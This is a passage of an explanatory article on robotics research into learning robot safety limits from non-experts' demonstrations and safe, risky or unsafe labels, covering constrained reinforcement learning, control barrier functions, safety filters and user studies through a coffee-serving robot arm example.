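# Learning safety limits from non-experts' demonstrations and labels

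## What does it mean to teach a machine a safety limit?

Learning safety limits from demonstrations and labels is an area of robotics research. Ordinarily an engineer specifies a robot's safety limits, for instance as a minimum distance between the robot and any human body. In this research, the limits come from non-experts, who use a robot or work beside it but have no training in robotics or control engineering. They demonstrate behaviour they consider safe, risky or unsafe, or label behaviour they watch, and a learning algorithm turns these examples into a restriction on what the robot does.

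The example from here on is a robot arm that sets down a cup of coffee while a person reaches for a book beside it. The robot may hit the person, or it may tip the cup too far and spill the coffee. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, set up this task with a real robot arm and had users demonstrate limits on how close the robot could come to their own arm and how far the cup could tilt.

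### The coffee task as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step. The state is everything about the scene at one moment that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the tilt of the cup, and the position of the person's hand. An action is the command the motors receive at that moment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a run (or trajectory) is one recorded sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The reward is a number for each step that measures success at the task. For the coffee arm, the reward could be large when the cup is in place and slightly negative for every second of delay. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search by trial and error for the policy with the highest total reward.

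A reward for speed favours a path that skims the reader's wrist over a slow detour. To rule the fast path out, the constrained version of the problem adds a second number, the cost, and a ceiling on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as follows, apart from an extra term that favours varied behaviour:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

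Here π is the policy, and r and c are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s at step t. E is the average over all the ways a run might turn out, and γ is a number just below one that gives later steps less weight. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most the threshold ε.

Suppose the cost is 1 at every step in which coffee leaves the cup and 0 otherwise. If ε is zero, the constraint is hard, and no run may spill anything. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, and some runs may spill, even badly, as long as the average cost stays within the threshold. A soft limit may be acceptable for coffee on the table, but it is much harder to defend for a blow to the person's arm. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) similarly say that rare failures may be acceptable in a robot vacuum cleaner, but that safety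 in a safety-critical system is a requirement that designers may not trade against performance.

### Why a penalty is not the same thing

An engineer could skip the constraint and subtract points from the reward whenever the arm does something unwelcome. Liu and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a small shortest-path example, which can be adapted to the coffee table. Suppose the straight path, over the open book and the reader's hand, earns 10 points and a detour around the book earns 9. A person demonstrating the task always takes the detour. One explanation is a penalty of 1.5 for passing over the book, which lowers the straight path to 8.5. Another is a constraint that forbids the space over the book. Both explanations produce the same behaviour on this table.

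Now somebody puts a jug in the way, which makes the detour longer, so it earns only 8. The straight path still earns 8.5 after the penalty. A robot that learned the penalty therefore carries hot coffee over the reader's hand, while a robot that learned the constraint goes round the jug. A bigger penalty would have kept the first robot off the straight path, but the demonstrations show only that the penalty is larger than 1.

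For a single fixed task, then, a well-chosen penalty can replace a constraint. But the right size for the penalty depends on the available rewards, which change from one task to the next. In this field, a constraint is a condition that must hold whatever reward the robot would gain by breaking it. That is why Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a requirement such as never hitting a pedestrian more natural as a hard constraint than as a deduction from a score. This rigidity also has a drawback, since the constrained arm would have to stop and wait if the jug blocked the detour completely.

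### Copying actions, inferring rewards, inferring limits

Learning from demonstration means deriving a machine's behaviour from examples that a person produces to teach it. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros et al., 2019) describes three ways to demonstrate a task. The user can move the robot's arm through the task by hand (kinesthetic teaching), steer it with a joystick or similar device (teleoperation), or do the task themselves while sensors record it. Kinesthetic teaching requires little instruction and suits robot arms well, but the recordings are often jerky and need smoothing. Recording a person doing the task is easiest for the person but hardest for the algorithm, which must translate human movements into robot movements.

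A designer then has to decide what the machine should learn from the recordings. One option is behaviour cloning, which copies the person's actions. It fits a policy to the recorded pairs of state and command, so that the machine gives similar commands in similar states. This is simple but brittle. If the coffee arm drifts a few centimetres from anything the user showed, its next command is a guess, and a poor guess carries it further off, so the errors accumulate. Liu and colleagues add that a cloned policy transfers badly to surroundings with different dynamics, meaning different rules for how an action changes the state. A heavier cup, for example, would change the dynamics.

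Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a demonstrator's actions to infer the reward they appear to be pursuing. From the coffee runs, it might infer that the user cares about speed, and cares roughly twice as much about keeping the cup level. The robot can then work out new actions for a table that nobody demonstrated on. Scobee and Sastry trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked which objective a given control law would be optimal for, and to Ng and Russell, who brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so researchers have to add assumptions to get a usable answer. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good.

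Inverse constraint learning, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, usually takes the reward as known and infers the constraints that the demonstrator respects. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the inferred constraints as ones that rule out highly rewarding behaviour which the expert could have chosen but did not. For example, if the aim is to set the cup down quickly and the user always goes round the book, although the way across it is shorter, then something about the way across is presumably forbidden. Knowing the reward removes some ambiguity, but the detour is still equally consistent with a ban on the air above the book and a ban on that whole half of the table. The wider ban is over-conservative, meaning that it forbids acceptable behaviour.

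### Keeping the arm on the safe side

A learned limit has to constrain the robot while it moves. Control engineers start from the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, such as the arm touching the person or coffee spilling on the table. A robot can be outside this set and still be unable to avoid entering it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. The coffee arm is also unsafe when it is ten centimetres from the reader's wrist and cannot brake within that distance. These states and the failure set together make up the backward reachable tube, or more plainly the inevitable-failure set. A safe set is a collection of states outside the failure set that the robot can stay within indefinitely, given the right actions.

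Finding some safe set is easy. A robot arm that is at rest, touches nobody and never moves again is in one, but it can't do useful work such as delivering coffee. Engineers want a safe set large enough for the robot to work in, and a component that keeps the robot inside it with as little interference as possible.

That component is a safety filter. It sits between the controller that performs the task and the motors, checks each command, and changes the command only when it would break the limit. Hsu and colleagues show that, in principle, there is an ideal filter that overrides a command only if it would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, and that designers can build such a filter without knowing the task. A user's limit could therefore stay in place when somebody replaces the coffee-serving program with a table-wiping one. In practice, the ideal filter can't be computed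 for most robots. The standard exact computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables and is feasible up to about six, while an arm with six joints has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint.

Most of the methods for non-expert users therefore rest on something cheaper, the control barrier function. This is a function of the state, usually written h, that gives every state a single number. It has to meet three conditions:

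- On safe states, h is zero or more.
- On unsafe states, h is negative.
- Wherever h is zero or more, it never falls faster than its present value allows. In symbols, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The simplest choice is α(h) = h. Suppose h is the number of centimetres by which the gap between the robot and the person's hand exceeds the user's minimum. With 40 centimetres to spare, the gap may shrink by up to 40 centimetres per second. With 5 centimetres to spare, it may shrink by up to 5 centimetres per second, and with nothing to spare, it must not shrink at all. The arm can therefore move freely when it is far from the hand, but must slow down as it gets close.

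The cap on how fast h can fall distinguishes a barrier function from a classifier of states. Yang and colleagues note that a robot which only picks actions with a positive h can race towards the boundary and be unable to stop when it gets there. In every safe state, some available command must also satisfy the cap. A real arm cannot change speed instantly, so if h measures only distance, no command can slow the arm enough to satisfy the cap when it is moving fast near the limit. The function then has to take speed into account. The expert-written barrier that Yang and colleagues used as a reference in one simulated test combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach.

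*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set exactly when h does not decrease at the set's edge. Several later formulations required that h not decrease anywhere. For the coffee arm, this would mean never moving closer to the person, even from the other end of the table. The modern condition, with α, allows some decrease in h away from the edge and still keeps the system inside. It also leads almost directly to a filter. At each instant, the filter chooses the command closest to the task controller's original command among those that satisfy the condition. If the original command already satisfies it, the filter leaves it unchanged.

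All of this requires a suitable h. Experts have mostly written h by hand, and Hsu and colleagues consider finding a valid one for complex robots an open research problem. Researchers in this area propose fitting h to states and runs that ordinary users have demonstrated or labelled.

### Whose limit, and safe in what sense

Physical safety concerns the chance of harm, while perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the robot. A robot can have one without the other. An arm that sweeps past a person at a distance it will reliably keep may be harmless and still make them pull a hand away. Another arm may approach so gently that nobody minds, even though the cup it is carrying is within a few degrees of spilling.

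Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that research on robots working close to people has focused mostly on physical safety, and that this limits the robots' adoption. They draw a comparison with driving, where a cautious person will not use a machine that seems reckless and a bolder person will give up on one that is too slow. The paper is a position statement with no experiment, so the link to adoption rests on earlier studies of trust in automation. The narrower claim that people differ in how much risk they tolerate is hard to dispute.

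Both engineers and users can set limits for physical safety and for perceived safety. The angle at which a full cup spills is a physical fact, but anyone who has carried coffee can show it without knowing any mechanics. An engineer can likewise fix a number for the right distance from a stranger's arm, even though that distance is partly a matter of taste. The two kinds of limit differ in scope. An engineer's limit comes from industry standards and the robot's mechanics, and applies to everyone. A user's limit applies only to that user, and perhaps only to one task, since the same person may feel differently about a robot arm that pours water and one that wipes a surface. Yang and colleagues accept whatever distance a user calls nearly dangerous, even when the expected harm at that distance is low.

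Prabhakar and Billard would run the user's filter alongside the standard ones. If every command has to pass all of them, a user can make the robot more careful than the engineers did, but not less careful. If the system relied on the user's limit alone, the robot could end up less careful than the standard filters would require.

### Where the idea came from

People taught robots tasks by demonstration before they taught them safety limits. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) dates the method's rise to the early 1980s, when manufacturers wanted to reduce the cost of programming factory robots by hand. An operator steered the arm through a job, and the system recorded its positions and forces and divided the recording into a chain of subgoals. Because demonstrations varied, researchers turned these chains into if-then rules with terms such as "close-to".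 Programmers still had to supply the distance at which an object counted as close. A user of the coffee robot now teaches much the same sort of number by moving an arm.

Work on forbidden behaviour came later and from several directions. Scobee and Sastry cite attempts to learn constraints from demonstrations as early as 2005, and several more from 2017 and 2018. Grollman and Billard published methods for learning from failed demonstrations in 2011 and 2012. In control research, Robey and colleagues learned a barrier function from expert demonstrations in 2020, but someone had to mark the unsafe regions beforehand. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, removed that requirement. They fitted a barrier function to whole runs, each given a single rating of safe, semi-safe or failed, and recovered the position of an obstacle that the algorithm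 had no prior information about. The robot was a simulated point on a plane, and they left tests on a real wheelchair for later.

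## Why might labelling behaviour be easier than setting numerical limits?

A user who wants the coffee arm to stay away from their wrist could simply type in a distance. In their 2022 position paper, Prabhakar and Billard argue that this may ask too much of somebody with no technical background. The argument has three premises:

- A safety limit may depend on the robot's kinematics (how its joints move it through space) and dynamics (how it speeds up and slows down), which users may not know.
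- Users can recognise behaviour that they consider risky or unsafe.
- People differ in how much risk they tolerate, so one factory setting will not suit everybody.

They therefore want users to label examples instead. In their illustration, a robot tosses objects to a person, who labels slow and fast tosses without having to name a speed.

A short calculation supports the point about dynamics, and other researchers have measured how much tolerance varies and how well novices demonstrate and rate robot behaviour. But the paper gives no experiment or reference for its claim that labelling is easier than setting a number, and none of the studies of novices compared users who set limits in centimetres with users who gave labels.

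### What a distance has to account for

Suppose the user asks for 20 cm between the arm and their hand. Whether that is enough depends on how far the arm travels before it stops. It covers some distance before the brakes act and some more while it slows down. For an arm with speed v, reaction time t and constant braking a, the total is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the arm has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². At 0.25 m/s, it travels 2.5 cm before braking and 1.6 cm while braking, so it stops in about 4 cm. At 1 m/s, it travels 10 cm before braking and 25 cm while braking, so it stops in 35 cm. The speed is four times higher, but the stopping distance is almost nine times longer because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

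A clearance of 20 cm is therefore five times what the slow arm needs, and on a crowded table it may rule out most of the useful paths. The same clearance is too small for the fast arm. If that arm starts to react 20 cm from the hand, it will still be moving at about 0.77 m/s when it reaches the hand.

These distances are right only if the hand keeps still. If the reader reaches towards the arm at 1 m/s, the hand moves about another 22 cm while the slow arm is stopping, so the 20 cm limit is too lax, even though it looked too strict before. The fast arm would need a limit of 95 cm. A user who picks a distance has to allow for the arm's speed, its brakes and their own movements at once.

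Someone who labels a robot arm's runs as safe or unsafe doesn't have to write a formula relating distance to speed. They might label a slow pass 15 cm from a person's hand safe and a fast pass at the same distance unsafe, so each label accounts for both distance and speed. But they can't see how quickly the arm can stop. If the fast arm passes 25 cm from a hand that happens to stay still, a labeller who isn't easily alarmed may well call the run safe, even though the arm could not have stopped in time if the hand had moved.

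The calculation is therefore an argument against a fixed number chosen by a user, but not against numerical limits in general. An engineer who knows the reaction time and the braking can program the robot to recalculate the distance at every moment. But the engineer can't use the formula to work out how close this particular person is willing to let the arm come.

### What the safety standards fix

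The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, uses such a formula. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare its 2011 and 2025 editions. The new edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. Its numerical limits concern speed, separation and contact:

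| Quantity | Limit in the 2025 edition | What the limit rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | "Reduced speed" means at most 250 mm/s | A fixed number |
| Separation | A minimum distance from a binding formula | Among other things, the system's reaction time and the person's speed |
| Contact | Reference values for force and pressure on 29 regions of the body | Pain thresholds, with separate values for clamping and for impacts from which the body part can recoil |

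The speed limit happens to match the slow arm's speed in the calculation. The contact limits come from measurements on people. Researchers at the University of Mainz studied the onset of pain in 100 subjects for the ISO committee, according to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a guide from Robotiq, which sells robot equipment. The firm that installs a robot must measure the forces and pressures of any contact the application allows.

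These limits protect a worker from pain and injury, but they don't account for personal tolerance. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) point out in *CALM* that the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not define the point at which a physically permissible approach becomes unacceptable to the person.

Many of the robots in this research also fall outside the standard, which covers only workplaces where the people present are working adults (ISO, 2025). Its exclusions include healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, service robots that the public can reach, and household products. The standard therefore does not cover an arm that serves coffee in somebody's kitchen or a robotic wheelchair, although other standards may apply to them.

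### How much people's tolerance varies

Gao and colleagues measured how far away people stop an approaching robot. Their 41 participants, mostly young adults from a university community, sat on a chair while a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards them at 0.4 m/s. They clicked a mouse when it was as close as they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four postures, with its hands between 0 and 45 cm in front of its torso. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm further away when its arms were fully extended than when its arms hung down.

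The researchers used the spread of these distances to estimate where the robot would have to stop so that 80% of people would not intervene. This stopping distance ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres, depending on the posture. Even with a separate setting for each posture, one person in five would want the robot to stop sooner, and for many of the others it would stop sooner than necessary.

The experiment also gives some support to the premise about recognition, since participants set a limit by watching and clicking, without naming a distance. But the researchers never asked them to name one, so the experiment can't show that giving a number would have been harder.

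What people recognise may also depend on the question they are asked. The participants did the task in a small room and in one twice as wide. Room size affected their comfort ratings and pupil responses, but the researchers detected no change in where participants stopped the robot. In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, Linard similarly warns that survey answers do not always match behaviour. A user who labels runs by comfort could end up with a different limit from one who labels them by whether they would have stopped the robot.

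One way to deal with differences between people is to keep the engineer's formula and add a single personal number. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, score the safety of a person whom a robot is approaching as

$$S = \left[\frac{d - \left(\frac{v^2}{2A} + D_{\min}\right)}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right]^{\rho}$$

and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Here d is the distance, v the closing speed and A the robot's strongest braking. D_min is the smallest allowable distance, for example 0.46 metres, and D_max is a distance that counts as fully safe, for example 3.7 metres. The exponent ρ is the personal part. Suppose a robot that can brake at 2 m/s² is 1.5 metres away and approaching at 1 m/s. With ρ = 1, the score is 0.24. For a relaxed person with ρ = 0.5, it rises to 0.49, and for a cautious one with ρ = 2, it drops to 0.06.

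They estimated ρ from the ratings of 61 participants, with an average age of 20, in a simulated medical evacuation. The robot transported 31 of them as casualties, and the other 30 watched as bystanders. Their responses differed but fell into a small number of types. This weakens the argument that each person must teach the robot because people differ. If there are only a few types, a manufacturer could offer a few presets and let the user pick one. The presets would have to take the situation into account, though, because the casualties and the bystanders perceived safety differently.

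To set a numerical limit, a user must first know which quantity to limit, and people do not always react to distance. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people found a robot more hesitant, weaker and rougher when it slowed down while avoiding them, but its distance from them had no strong effect of its own on most of their ratings. Distance mattered more in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), a study of driverless factory vehicles. Its ten participants named the sideways gap and the point where the vehicle began to swerve as the main sources of discomfort. A user can label a whole run without knowing which quantity matters, although the learning algorithm then has to find out what the person was reacting to.

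### Producing an example or judging one

Prabhakar and Billard describe learning from demonstration as intuitive even for novices. But *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) starts from evidence that users, especially novices, find it difficult to teach robots by demonstration.

Success rates vary a lot with the task. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people, five of whom had never guided a robot arm by hand, taught an arm three tasks. The robot then replayed each of the 168 demonstrations, most of them at least three times. Replays of hand-guided demonstrations succeeded 88% of the time for picking up a peg, 83% for touching a probe to a measuring point and 58% for winding a cable. The figures were 99%, 80% and 53% with a joystick, and 93%, 72% and 49% with hand gestures. The researchers judged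 about 4% of the demonstrations unsafe to replay freely because they could have damaged the robot or the equipment.

Most of the failures were handling errors, such as a poor grasp or a misaligned probe, and few came from misunderstanding the job. This fits the case for labels, because the participants seem to have known what a good run looked like even when they could not produce one, and labelling requires only that knowledge. However, the study did not test labelling, and it measured whether the robot could repeat a job, not whether it could learn a limit.

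Some limits are awkward to demonstrate. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), ten non-experts taught an arm to pick up an object without stopping. At a speed they were comfortable with, they needed an average of 5.4 minutes and 19 rounds of corrections. When asked for a fast demonstration, they were generally unable to give one or uncomfortable doing so. To show the coffee arm that 1 m/s is too fast near their hand, a user would have to swing the arm past their own hand at that speed. Labelling a video of such a run is much easier and safer.

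Prabhakar and Billard developed their 2021 method with a robotic standing wheelchair in mind. Good demonstrations are scarce because the wheelchair can't move sideways, its controls are hard to master, and attempts to steer it around obstacles often fail. Their simulation didn't test how well people label, because the ratings of the successful runs came from a formula for the distance to the obstacle.

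The 2022 paper suggests that the robot could generate runs itself, or replay runs from earlier users, so that a new user would only have to label them and not drive the robot. The algorithm might need just as many examples, but each would take less of the user's time, which Prabhakar and Billard consider the more relevant measure. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) also notes that demonstrations can require considerable expertise and be difficult to give on complex systems.

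Novices who have trouble giving demonstrations may improve with training. Zhu and colleagues used an algorithm to train a group of novices to teach a robot better. Their teaching, judged by the accuracy of what the robot learned, improved by 79% on average, and by 64% for skills the training had not covered.

How hard it is to demonstrate a task also depends on the equipment. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices who steered a robot remotely succeeded in 53% of their attempts, compared with 90% for experts. Another group of novices, whose display hid less of the scene, reached 74%. Each novice group had only six people and the expert group had four, and results varied widely between individual novices. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) found that people needed less practice to guide an arm by hand than to steer it remotely, but all 12 participants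 were computer science or engineering students, and half considered themselves experts. Better tools and a little training could therefore narrow the gap in difficulty between demonstrating and labelling for an ordinary arm, but they would not make demonstrating a near miss any more pleasant.

### Good or bad, or a score out of ten

Labels are only useful if people apply them consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 online workers, who watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell them that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred. The table shows how often people agreed with their own earlier rating. The last column shows the calculated rate for someone picking answers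 at random.

| Rating | What counts as agreement | Observed | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

People repeat their exact answer far more often with two options than with eleven. Most of that advantage comes from the coarser scale, and it disappears once a difference of two points counts as agreement. Even with two options, people were not very consistent. They gave 76% of the clips the same label both times, when coin flips would give 50%, although the researchers had chosen the task because it was easy to understand.

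The experiment's other results are also mixed. Yu and colleagues compared each person's two sets of ratings and found a significant shift in 15 of the 45 people who used two labels and in 27 of the 45 who gave scores. People who used two labels also differed less from one another. But both groups took about half an hour, and a robot learned a reaching task better from the scores than from the good and bad labels after the researchers had corrected for the way people use the scale.

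This evidence concerns how to rate behaviour, and bears only indirectly on whether ratings should replace numerical limits. Someone who gives a clip a score of 7 is still judging something they have just seen, and doesn't need to know about braking distances. The clips also showed progress on a harmless task. People might be more consistent when rating an arm that nearly hits somebody, or less consistent when rating one that passes at a middling distance, where a safety limit would have to lie.

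Simple labels also carry little information. Wilde and colleagues point out that a choice between two runs gives the robot at most one bit, and the same holds for a label with two values. A third value, such as "risky", raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that too few or too many rating classes can make learning worse. Three labels are therefore a plausible compromise, though the best number probably depends on the task.

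Both labels and scores can also depend on what the robot has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that whether people give positive or negative feedback on an action depends partly on the learner's current behaviour. A user might call a pass at 15 cm safe after watching the coffee arm pass several times at 5 cm, but risky after several passes at 40 cm. A distance in centimetres is harder to choose, but once the user has entered it, it doesn't change with the robot's behaviour.

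## How do labels of safe, risky and unsafe become a safety limit?

A label describes a finished run, but a safety filter has to evaluate the next command, often in a state that no run has visited. Prabhakar and Billard's 2021 algorithm turns each run's label into inequalities and fits a control barrier function h to them. The filter then uses h as it would use a hand-written barrier function.

### An inequality for every label

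Each run has one label: safe, semi-safe (meaning risky) or failed. The algorithm replaces these words with numbers, r_s for safe runs, r_b for semi-safe runs and r_f for failed runs, in this order:

$$r_f < 0 \le r_b < r_s$$

For the coffee arm, r_f might be −0.5, r_b 0.1 and r_s 0.5.

The barrier function is a sum of radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps that peak at a centre and fade with distance from it. With Gaussian bumps, the sum is

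$$h(x) = \sum_j \theta_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - c_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here x is the state, c_j is the centre of bump j, σ sets the width of the bumps, and θ_j is the height of bump j, which can be negative. Once the centres and width are fixed, fitting h means choosing the heights. The sum fades to zero far from every centre, so h gives little information about states that the bumps don't cover.

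In simplified form, the algorithm chooses the heights by solving this problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\quad & \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \\
\text{subject to}\quad & h(x_i) \ge r_s && \text{(states in safe runs)}\\
& h(x_i) \ge r_b && \text{(states in semi-safe runs)}\\
& h(x_i) \le r_f + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0 && \text{(states in failed runs)}\\
& \nabla h(x_i)\cdot f(x_i,u_i) + \alpha(h(x_i)) \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} && \text{(states and commands in successful runs)}
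\end{aligned}$$

The first term in the top line keeps the heights small, which favours a smooth function. Each slack variable ξ_i measures how far h may exceed the value set by a failed run's label at state x_i, and the constant C sets how heavily that slack is penalised. The last line is the dynamics condition, which concerns commands, not labels.

Successful and failed runs need different treatment because a run is only as safe as its worst moment. If the closest pass in a semi-safe run should score 0.1, every other moment should score at least 0.1, so the same lower bound applies to every state in the run. A failed run may have been harmless until the last half-second, so an upper bound of −0.5 on all its states would be wrong for most of them.

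Suppose a failed coffee run passes through three states at the far end of the table before the arm hits the reader's hand. Safe runs pass through the same three states, so h must be at least 0.5 there, but the failed run's label requires −0.5 or less. Satisfying both conditions takes a slack of 1 at each of the three states, which adds 3C to the total. No safe run passes through the collision, so h can fall to −0.5 there without any slack. Minimizing the total therefore identifies the collision as the unsafe state, even though nobody marked when it happened. The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning when a single score covers a whole run.

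### A usable command in every state

The first three inequalities only sort states. The dynamics condition adds the cap on how fast h may fall and requires a command that satisfies it. Here u_i is the command recorded in state x_i, and f(x_i, u_i) is the resulting rate of change of the state, so the first term is the rate at which h changes. α sets the cap, as before, and γ_dyn is a small safety margin.

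Prabhakar and Billard set α(h) = h and γ_dyn = 0.1, so h plus its rate of change must be at least 0.1. For a simple arm whose commands are speeds, one candidate is h = distance to the hand minus 0.3 m. If a recorded run approached the hand at 0.1 m/s from 0.5 m away, h is 0.2 and falls by 0.1 per second. The sum is 0.1, which just meets the condition. An approach at 0.2 m/s from the same distance would give zero and fail, and the algorithm would have to find another h that is either higher at that state or falls more slowly towards the hand.

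The algorithm closely follows one in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020), which explains why sorting states into safe and unsafe is not enough. An earlier method trained a classifier to separate safe regions from unsafe ones, but its training did not ensure that the robot had a command that would keep it in the safe region. Robey and colleagues use the expert's commands as proof that such a command exists. They advise experts to demonstrate moving away from danger, because those commands most easily satisfy the condition for staying in the safe region.

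Robey and colleagues also prove that the condition holds between the recorded states if these states are close enough together and the function does not change too sharply. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of states needed by 4 on a plane, but by 4,096 for an arm with twelve state variables. Demonstrations reduce this number by limiting the region that the states must cover. The proof also requires a known model of how the robot moves. Prabhakar and Billard left formal guarantees for their version to later work.

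The two methods differ most in where the unsafe examples come from. Robey and colleagues calculate them, placing them in a thin layer around the region that the expert's runs cover. This can make h too conservative, since a state may count as unsafe just because the expert never went there. Prabhakar and Billard take their unsafe examples from runs that failed.

### From the fitted function to a slower arm

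Once h is available, the filter can do its usual job of changing the task controller's command u_task as little as possible. Ames and colleagues write this as follows:

$$\min_u\; \lVert u - u_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

For an arm moving straight towards a person who stays still, this reduces to a formula for the approach speed. Suppose the fit has produced h = d − d_min, where d is the distance to the person and d_min is the learned limit, and α(h) = kh, where k is the decay rate. Then

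$$v = \min\big(v_{\text{task}},\; k\,(d - d_{\min})\big)$$

With a limit of 0.3 m, a decay rate of 1 per second and the arm 0.5 m away, h is 0.2. If the task controller commands 0.5 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s. If that command continues, the arm keeps slowing down. The remaining distance to the limit shrinks from 20 cm to about 7 cm after one second and 1 cm after three, and in theory never reaches zero.

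Now suppose the user has grown used to the arm and changes the labels from unsafe to safe on some runs that came within 0.2 to 0.3 m. Prabhakar and Billard propose this kind of update in their 2022 position paper. The user relabels existing runs, preferably ones near the old boundary, and the algorithm fits a new h. If the limit moves to 0.2 m, h at the same spot rises to 0.3, and the filter allows 0.3 m/s without any change to the coffee-serving program.

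| Learned limit | Decay rate | Speed allowed at 0.5 m | Distance at which a 0.5 m/s approach starts to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1 per second | 0.2 m/s | 0.8 m |
| 0.2 m | 1 per second | 0.3 m/s | 0.7 m |
| 0.3 m | 2 per second | 0.4 m/s | 0.55 m |

The last row has the original limit, but the arm approaches faster and brakes later. Two users could agree on how close the arm may come and still disagree about how it should approach. The three labels contain no direct information about the decay rate, which the designer sets.

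In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) let a user teach this second setting while the minimum distance stays fixed. The operator flies a drone with a hand controller that pushes back when a barrier function requires a correction. Afterwards, the operator replays the flight and marks a few moments where the push should have been stronger or weaker. An algorithm then adjusts the two numbers that govern how early and how firmly the system responds. In one simulated flight, this gave a 23% lower mean squared error between the forces the system produced and those the operator wanted. The learned settings also ran on a real drone in a flight, but Zhang and Tron did not compare different users.

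The formula for v also holds only if the person keeps still. If the reader's hand moves towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the gap closes at that speed even when the arm stops. With a limit of 0.3 m and a decay rate of 1 per second, if the filter has a measurement of the hand's speed, it would make the arm back away at 0.1 m/s.

### What the middle label adds

Suppose a user watches three runs in which the arm passes 15, 25 and 40 cm from their hand, and finds them unsafe, risky and safe. If the only labels were safe and unsafe, the limit would lie somewhere between 15 and 25 cm if the user called the middle run safe, or between 25 and 40 cm if they called it unsafe. With three labels, the same runs give two boundaries. Behaviour stops being comfortable somewhere between 40 and 25 cm, and stops being acceptable somewhere between 25 and 15 cm.

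In the fit, r_b is zero or slightly above, so semi-safe runs mark states where h should be low but not negative. Because r_s is larger, h is higher in states that the user considers safer. Prabhakar and Billard use this ordering to adapt the limit to a person's tolerance. The filter can keep h at or above some level c instead of zero. With h = d − 0.3 m, a cautious user could choose c = 0.1 m, which moves the limit to 0.4 m and cuts the permitted speed at 0.5 m to 0.1 m/s.

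One fitted function h could then work for several people, as long as they rank situations in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. A user who minds fast movements more than close ones may rank situations differently and would then need another h.

Changing the level also weakens the support from the dynamics condition. At level c, the cap on how fast h may fall becomes ḣ ≥ −α(h − c), where ḣ is the rate of change of h. This is stricter than the cap used in the fit. With α(h) = h, a recorded command that met the original condition with a margin of γ_dyn is guaranteed to meet the new one only if c is no larger than γ_dyn. In Prabhakar and Billard's simulation, γ_dyn was 0.1 and ratings were five times the distance to the obstacle, so the guarantee covers a shift of only 0.02 units of distance. Other commands may well work at higher levels, but the fit does not check them.

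A different kind of function avoids this problem. Reachability methods compute a safety value V for each state, which is the smallest safety margin the robot will meet in the future if it acts as safely as it can. With ℓ(s) as the margin in state s and f(s, a) as the state that follows action a, the value satisfies

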